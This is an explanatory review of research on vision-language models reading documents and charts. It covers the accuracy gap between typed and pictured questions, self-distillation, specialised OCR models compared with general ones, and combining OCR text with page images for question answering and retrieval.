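Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when questions were images instead of typed text, but it recovered all 63 points when it worked from its own transcript of the images. Its answers averaged 122 words for typed questions and 4 for images. One problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour overall, after covering 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second. The model worked out from the typed version that the hiker had one hour left for 6 miles, but when shown the image it answered 12 miles per hour without any working.

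How the question is split between text and image can matter just as much. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 94.9% right when the instruction and the problem were both in the image, but 4.5% when the instruction was typed and only the problem was in the image. Poor visual perception can't explain that difference, because the model had to read the problem from the image both times.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models reason less when the question is an image, and that this causes most of the gap. The evidence is good for Qwen3-VL-8B but weaker in general. InternVL3-8B wrote slightly longer answers to images (142 words, against 131 for text) and still lost 35 points. Among more than 5,000 errors, calculation mistakes made up 16.7% of those on images and 11.1% of those on text, but this difference was no longer significant when they compared errors within the same model and benchmark. They acknowledge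 that their evidence doesn't fully establish the cause.

The font also changed accuracy by up to 38 points, and one that imitates handwriting lowered it the most. When two models transcribed samples of text in this font, they got only 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong, and questions with more transcription errors weren't significantly more likely to get wrong answers. The samples were small, with 50 questions per model and benchmark.

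On questions about scientific papers, the gap was reversed, with GPT-5.2 scoring 51.9 on typed text and 77.3 on page images. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because real pages resemble the documents in the models' training data, which would support the training-data account. However, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 on plain images of the same text. The use of real pages can therefore account for only about 6 of the 25 points, and something about the typed version, perhaps its length, must have lowered that score.

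### Training a model on its own working

If a model can solve a problem when it is typed but not when it is shown as an image, its solutions to the typed version can serve as training data. Sun and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on the typed GSM8K training problems and kept the solutions that ended in the right answer. They paired each solution with an image of its problem and fine-tuned the language model on about 7,000 pairs, with the encoder frozen. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own output.

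Training took about two hours on one GPU. Accuracy on pictured problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, while accuracy on typed ones stayed at about 94%. Training the same way on general-knowledge questions instead of arithmetic cut the gap between typed and pictured problems on GSM8K from 63 points to 9, so the model wasn't just memorising how to solve one kind of problem.

Training only the encoder also raised accuracy on problems shown as images, to 85.3%, so self-distillation doesn't show which part of the model caused the failures.

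Self-distillation did much less for harder visual questions. On the version of MMMU-Pro that puts a whole university-level question, figures included, into one image, accuracy changed by at most 1.33 points. The GSM8K images contain a few lines of sharp print, so a model that learns to reason about them hasn't necessarily learned to read a merged table header or the height of a bar. Most models also gained only modestly from extra reasoning on Chartography's professional charts.

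Low effort is partly a training-data problem too, because the answers in the training data can be at fault as well as the images. A model trained mostly on brief answers to questions about images may well learn to answer briefly. Sun and colleagues recommend training models to reason at length about images instead of relying on short answers to visual questions.

### Giving a model the correct readings

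Another way to separate reading from reasoning is to give the model the information it would otherwise have to read from the chart. In *CURV*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 60 questions drawn at random from CharXiv. In half of the conditions, they also gave the model the relevant chart information, written down by people.

| Input | Answer immediately | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
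| Chart only | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| Chart and correct readings | 61.7% | 86.7% |

Correct readings alone gave the model 11 more right answers, and reasoning alone gave it 6 more. Together they gave it 26 more, which is more than the sum of the separate gains, as expected if many questions require both a correct value and several steps of reasoning.

When GPT-4o reasoned from the chart alone, 17 of its 28 errors (61%) were misreadings. MatSciBench traced a similar share of errors, 69%, to wrong data from figures, although the two studies used different models and questions.

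The supplied readings probably helped the model with more than reading the image. A person who writes down the values needed for a question has also decided which values matter, and models often choose the wrong row or curve. The sample is also small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Even so, correct readings raised the score by 33 points when the model reasoned, which is too large a gain to attribute to chance.

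Such a test shows where an answer went wrong, but not why. A model could misread a bar because the image was too small, because its encoder was trained on few charts, or because its language model failed to use the right visual tokens.

### Seen but not used

Models often attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. In an example from *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a model read the bus number 727 as 720 although its attention was on the correct digits. Enlarging a region chosen using the models' own attention raised one Qwen model's DocVQA score from 77.3 to as much as 84.1 and LLaVA-1.5's from 18.1 to as much as 25.5.

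Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had encoded the evidence but gave it too little weight. However, enlarging a region also gives the encoder more pixels per letter, so the gain could equally come from higher resolution.

Visual arithmetic provides clearer cases because the numbers are easy to check. *GSM8K-V* (2025) turns GSM8K's word problems into pictures, so models must infer the quantities from the scenes. Of 24 models, 20 scored above 90% on the typed problems, but performance fell sharply on the pictures. Models did relatively well when signs or icons showed the quantities and much worse when they had to work out a ratio or percentage from several scenes.

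Counting seems to be one of the main obstacles. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve Visual Math Equations?* (2025) replaces the numbers in equations with repeated pictures, so that three apples and two pears might stand for 3x + 2y. Models solved the written equations and recognised the objects, but failed when they had to count the objects to get the numbers. They also had trouble combining skills they could use separately.

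The count may be in the visual tokens even when the model gets it wrong. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trained small classifiers to count parts of objects from the output of two frozen encoders. The classifiers gave the exact counts for 61.7% of objects with Qwen3.5-27B's encoder and 44.7% with Gemma 4 31B's, compared with 3.0% and 4.0% for the full models. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on 800 similar objects, but the encoders' output must still have contained the information they used. Similarly, frozen CLIP's visual tokens contained more information about charts than the language model could use before training.

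Training only the language model raised accuracy on one of the benchmark's tasks to 68.6%. A shortage of training data could still be a cause, because the language model improved by training on suitable examples. These tests use objects and invented scenes, so the balance between missing and unused information could be different for documents.

### One encoder, two language models

The most direct test of the language model's role is to replace it and keep everything else the same. The *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* does this by comparing two families of language models, Llama 3 and Zamba2, in the small training runs that led its developers to add more documents. Llama 3 is a standard transformer, in which each token can draw on every earlier token through attention. Zamba2 replaces most of the attention layers with layers that compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, which makes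 it faster on long inputs.

The developers connected both families to the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL and trained all the models on the same 790,000 examples.

| Language model | DocVQA | InfographicVQA | ChartQA | RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 82.2 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 48.0 |
| Zamba2, 2.7 billion | 62.5 | 22.7 | 64.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.4 | 48.9 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
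| Zamba2, 7 billion | 85.0 | 48.3 | 74.1 | 60.6 |

At about 3 billion parameters, replacing Llama with Zamba2 as the language model lowered the DocVQA score by 20 points and halved the InfographicVQA score, but slightly raised the score on everyday scenes. The larger Zamba2 model almost matches its Llama counterpart.

The developers attribute the gap to the small number of long, text-rich documents in the training mixture. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama models learned from the same mixture. Zamba2 may need more examples to learn the same skill.

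The 2.7-billion-parameter model's attention layers also lack rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart two tokens are. This could matter for documents, because reading a table or a page depends heavily on the positions of words. The smaller Zamba2 model, with 1.2 billion parameters, has these embeddings and scored 67.4 on DocVQA, five points more than the larger one.

The report also compares encoders, each paired with the 2.7-billion-parameter Zamba2 model. The average over six tests was 61.9 with CLIP, 66.2 with SigLIP 2 and 73.1 with the Qwen2.5-VL encoder. But the report's comparison of language models gives an average of 54.8 for what appears to be the same pairing of Zamba2 and the Qwen2.5-VL encoder. Until the developers explain the difference, these figures can't show whether the choice of encoder matters more than the choice of language model.

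## Do specialised OCR models read better than general ones?

Most users can't replace a model's encoder or language model, but they can choose a specialised OCR model trained mainly to parse documents. The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) traces today's parsers to pretrained image encoders and language models that came from outside OCR. Specialised and general models therefore often start from the same components and differ in later training.

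### Region by region, or the whole page at once

Specialised systems follow one of two designs. A pipeline divides the work into steps:

1. A layout model draws a box around each block of the page and labels it as text, a table, a formula or a picture.
2. The system puts the boxes in reading order.
3. A recognition model reads each box separately and writes tables as HTML and formulas as LaTeX.
4. A program joins the pieces into one file.

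GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL use separate components to find regions of the page and read them, while MinerU2.5 uses one multimodal model for both. Cropping gives the recogniser larger letters and less text to keep track of. But early mistakes carry through. If the layout model misses a footnote, the recogniser never receives it. Pipelines also take a lot of work to adapt. Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026) point out in *LightOnOCR* that a new kind of document may require new labels for layout, table structure and reading order, and then changes to several stages.

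An end-to-end model takes the page image and writes the whole page as markup in one pass. Developers can adapt it by training on more pages paired with transcripts. However, the model has to find, order and copy every block in that one pass. Jiang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *ABot-OCR Technical Report*, note that after ordinary training such models still produce unclosed tags and table rows of inconsistent width. They expect end-to-end models to win eventually, but they labelled the web pages in their training set with a pipeline because they considered pipelines more stable.

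### How two specialised models learned to read

Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, built an end-to-end model to test how much text an image can carry in a few visual tokens. The model copied about 97% of the text correctly when a page had up to ten text tokens per visual token, and about 60% at nearly twenty. Its encoder combines two existing encoders, SAM and CLIP. They trained the full model on 70% OCR data, 20% general images and 10% plain text.

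The OCR data included 30 million PDF pages in about 100 languages, of which 25 million were in Chinese or English. A program extracted most of the transcripts from the text stored in the files. For 4 million of the Chinese and English pages, layout and OCR models added the position and type of each block. The team also used 3 million Word documents, 20 million web images with scene text, 10 million rendered charts, 5 million chemical formulas and a million geometry diagrams. They included general images with captions or object positions to preserve some ability to handle ordinary pictures.

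Before this, Wei and colleagues trained the encoder with a small language model on all of the OCR images (about 69 million) and 100 million general images from LAION. So even this specialised model's encoder was trained on more general web images than OCR images, in addition to the earlier training of SAM and CLIP.

LightOnOCR-2, from the company LightOn, has only a billion parameters. It learned mostly by reproducing Markdown transcripts of page images made by a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The full training mixture had 43 million pages, with an emphasis on scans, French documents and scientific papers. Images could measure up to 1,540 pixels on their longest side, compared with 1,024 in the first version.

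A student model can learn its teacher's mistakes. If Qwen3-VL corrects a typo while transcribing a page, the label contains the correction, and the student learns to correct text instead of copying it. Labels taken from source code avoid this problem. For part of the training data, an NVIDIA tool compiled the LaTeX source of arXiv papers and recorded the text and exact position of every region as it drew each page.

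The team also added blank pages, for which the correct output is an empty string. A model trained only on pages with text may invent a sentence or repeat itself when given a blank page. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded outputs that passed automatic checks, such as whether a formula displays properly, and penalised repetition. The share of outputs stuck in a loop fell from 1.14% to 0.50%.

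On olmOCR-Bench, which applies pass-or-fail tests to each page, LightOnOCR-2 scored 83.2, ahead of the 9-billion-parameter Chandra (81.7) and the 8-billion-parameter olmOCR-2 (80.4). Reinforcement learning raised its overall score by 1.4 points but lowered its score on old scans from 47.0 to 42.2. The model also reads poorly outside its main training languages. On OmniDocBench, its normalised edit distance for text, where lower is better, is 0.08 in English and 0.32 in Chinese. Taghadouini and colleagues list non-Latin scripts and handwriting as its main limits.

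### Comparing the types on the same pages

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* includes 13 pipelines, 19 end-to-end specialists and 26 general models. The table averages their published PureDocBench scores by type. The last three columns cover the clean, digitally worn and real versions of the pages.

| Type | Clean pages | Real pages | Text | Tables | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | 67.3 | 53.0 | 63.7 | 65.7 | 53.0 |
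| End-to-end specialists | 68.9 | 55.9 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 55.1 |
| General models | 69.6 | 60.3 | 65.0 | 70.1 | 62.5 |

On clean pages, pipelines, end-to-end specialist models and general models score within about two points of one another. On real pages, pipelines lose 14.2 points, end-to-end specialists 13.0 and general models 9.3.

General models have a clear lead on formulas. They also lead on tables, but one of the pipelines, OpenOCR, scored zero there, and without it the pipelines would average 71.2 and come first. End-to-end specialists are slightly ahead on plain text and reading order.

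Some small specialised models match or beat much larger general ones. MinerU2.5-Pro, with 1.2 billion parameters, averages 70.1 over the three versions, the same as Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion. Kimi K2.6 has about 800 times as many parameters, but it uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so the difference in computation is closer to 27 times. WeVisDoc-2B scores 73.7, four points more than Qwen3.5-27B.

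These pairs are weaker evidence about specialisation than they seem, because model size predicts parsing scores poorly even among general models. Qwen3.5-9B averages 70.9, also ahead of Kimi K2.6, while the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averages 66.7.

It is fairer to compare a specialised model with the general model it came from. Jiang and colleagues built ABot-OCR by training Qwen3-VL-2B further on documents. On PureDocBench, ABot-OCR scores 76.9 on clean pages and 61.8 on real photographed ones, against 66.4 and 54.1 for Qwen3-VL-2B. Specialised training therefore helped this small model on both, but more on clean pages, so ABot-OCR's score drops further between the two (15.2 points against 12.3).

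### Narrow training data

The specialists' larger losses may come from training on too narrow a range of pages. *FinixDoc* (2026), a report on parsing financial documents, concludes that specialists' advantages are largely confined to clean, regular pages.

Model size explains part of the difference, though. Five Qwen models with 4 billion parameters or fewer lose an average of 11.6 points on real pages, compared with 9.3 for all general models. Most specialists are also small, so roughly half of their extra loss may come from size rather than narrow training data. PureDocBench didn't control the models' training data, so its results can't show whether narrow data causes the rest.

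The choice of test matters at least as much. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 95.2 for GLM-OCR and 90.3 for DeepSeek-OCR-2 on a recent version of OmniDocBench, compared with 86.6 for the general GPT-5.2. On PureDocBench's clean pages, the two specialists fall to 68.7 and 55.5, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scores 74.2. The images are sharp in both tests, so the more likely cause of the drop is that the specialists suit OmniDocBench's kinds of page better than PureDocBench's, as with PaddleOCR-VL-1.6.

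Specialised models can also beat general ones on a test that includes photographs. *MonkeyOCRv2* reports results on MDPBench, which has digital and photographed pages in 17 languages. A parser with 0.7 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, and GLM-OCR and MinerU2.5-Pro did better still. On *MORE*'s multilingual pages, the best specialist also beat the general Qwen models. So specialists do well on the kinds of document their developers prepared for, which can include photographs.

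### Text, image or both?

A user can combine the two kinds of model by having a specialised one transcribe the page and a general one then answer questions from the transcript, the page image or both.

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) compares these options on MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about documents that average 48 pages. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B only the pages that contain the evidence, so that finding the right page would not affect the comparison. "Embedded text" is the text stored in the PDF, and "parser text" is PaddleOCR-VL's transcript. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by where the evidence appears.

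| Input | All questions | Text | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded text | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.6 | 18.5 |
| Parser text | 38.8 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 19.1 |
| Page images | 45.6 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Parser text and page images | 52.5 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 45.5 |

Images more than doubled accuracy on charts, where a transcript often leaves out what the question asks about. For tables, the transcript was better than the image, and adding the image to the transcript made no difference.

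The low image resolution probably contributed to the weak result on tables. The researchers capped each page at 501,760 pixels, which leaves 10-point letters on an A4 page about 5 pixels tall. They also tested caps ranging from below this setting to 50% above it. Across that range, accuracy on tables rose by 17.1 points when the model had only images, but didn't rise when it also had parser text.

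The transcript and the images also compensate for each other's faults. On documents that began as digital files, switching between three parsers changed accuracy by up to 15.7 points when the model had only the transcript, and by up to 4.2 when it also had the images. On scans, parser quality still mattered. There may be little reason to run a parser on a PDF with usable embedded text, since that text with images scored 51.6 and used 29% fewer tokens than parser text with images.

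Some models do no better with both parser text and images than with parser text alone. Llama 3.2 11B scored 34.3% with parser text and 33.3% with both. On LongDocURL, a second test that uses only digital files, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.1% with images, 68.0% with parser text and 71.9% with both.

Combining the inputs matters less for forms and invoices. In *OCR or Not?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had general models extract fields such as dates and amounts from two sets of business documents at the software company SAP, one from supply chains and one from finance. They scored the results by F1, which balances the share of extracted values that are correct against the share of correct values the model found. The table averages the two sets.

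| Model | Page image | OCR text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Nova Pro | 71.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that strong models may not need OCR. This holds for the Gemini models, but models that read images less well did much worse without the OCR text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's advantage with images also comes from one set of documents. It scored 87.3 with images and 78.4 with text on supply-chain documents, but 66.4 with images and 69.8 with text on financial ones. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably depend less on OCR text.

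The types of error also differed. Models given only images misread more characters, while those given only text made more mistakes that came from errors in the OCR text or confusion about the field descriptions. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model working from the image understands the page's layout better.

### Searching a large collection

A company with thousands of documents can't give them all to a model for every question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds the passages that best match the question, and a language model answers from them. A misread word can cause errors at both steps, by hiding the passage from the search and by misleading the model.

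*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how OCR affects question answering, using 8,561 pages and 8,498 questions from areas such as law, finance and newspapers. Answers based on a human-corrected transcript had an average F1 of 36.1. Answers based on the best OCR system tested, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had 31.1, a relative loss of 14%. The pipeline MinerU came second with 30.0, and the end-to-end model GOT had 24.6.

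The pipeline, MinerU, and the general model, Qwen2.5-VL, failed in different places. On questions that required joining paragraphs in the right order, MinerU scored 17.8, close to the 18.7 obtained with the corrected transcript, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 8.8. On charts, Qwen2.5-VL scored 19.0 and MinerU 9.3, since MinerU doesn't parse charts. On dense newspaper pages, MinerU scored 25.6 and Qwen2.5-VL 17.4.

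Edit distance didn't predict which transcripts would be useful. MinerU had a lower edit distance than Marker, another pipeline (0.24 against 0.28), but searches found more of the evidence in Marker's text.

The supplement to *OCR Hinders RAG* also tests searching and answering from page images, without transcripts. This scored 40.2, compared with 40.6 for Qwen2.5-VL's transcripts, 37.9 for MinerU's and 46.8 for corrected transcripts. The benchmark may favour text, because GPT-4o wrote the questions from the corrected transcripts and the team removed charts without clear numeric values. On MMLongBench-Doc, where the questions depend more on figures, the best image-based search ranked 81% of the required evidence pages among its first five results, against 58% for an ordinary keyword search. However, the image-based search needed 9.4 GB of graphics memory, while the keyword search ran without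 a graphics processor.

### Which model for which job

A small specialised model is the best choice for converting large numbers of clean, printed pages to text, if it covers the language. LightOnOCR-2 processes 5.7 pages a second on one Nvidia H100 processor, so a million pages would take about two days. At the prices Shen and colleagues list, the same job would cost about $2,500 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $6,000 with GPT-4o.

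A leading general model is safer for photographs of unfamiliar documents and for pages with many formulas. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.2 points lower on PureDocBench's real pages than on its clean ones, while TeleOCR, the best specialist on the clean pages, scored 18.1 points lower. Both types sometimes rewrite names, codes and misspellings instead of copying them exactly, so such text needs a separate check.

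For questions about reports with charts and tables, the evidence favours giving a general model both the text and the page images. Images are slow to process on modest hardware. In the MMLongBench-Doc tests, the model took about 24 seconds to process its input with images and 1.5 seconds with parser text alone, so text alone makes sense for documents that are nearly all prose.

A strong general model can extract fields from invoices and forms using the image alone, which saves a company from maintaining a separate OCR system. Shen and colleagues got opposite results for the same model on two sets of documents, so a company would need to test the model with and without OCR on its own forms.
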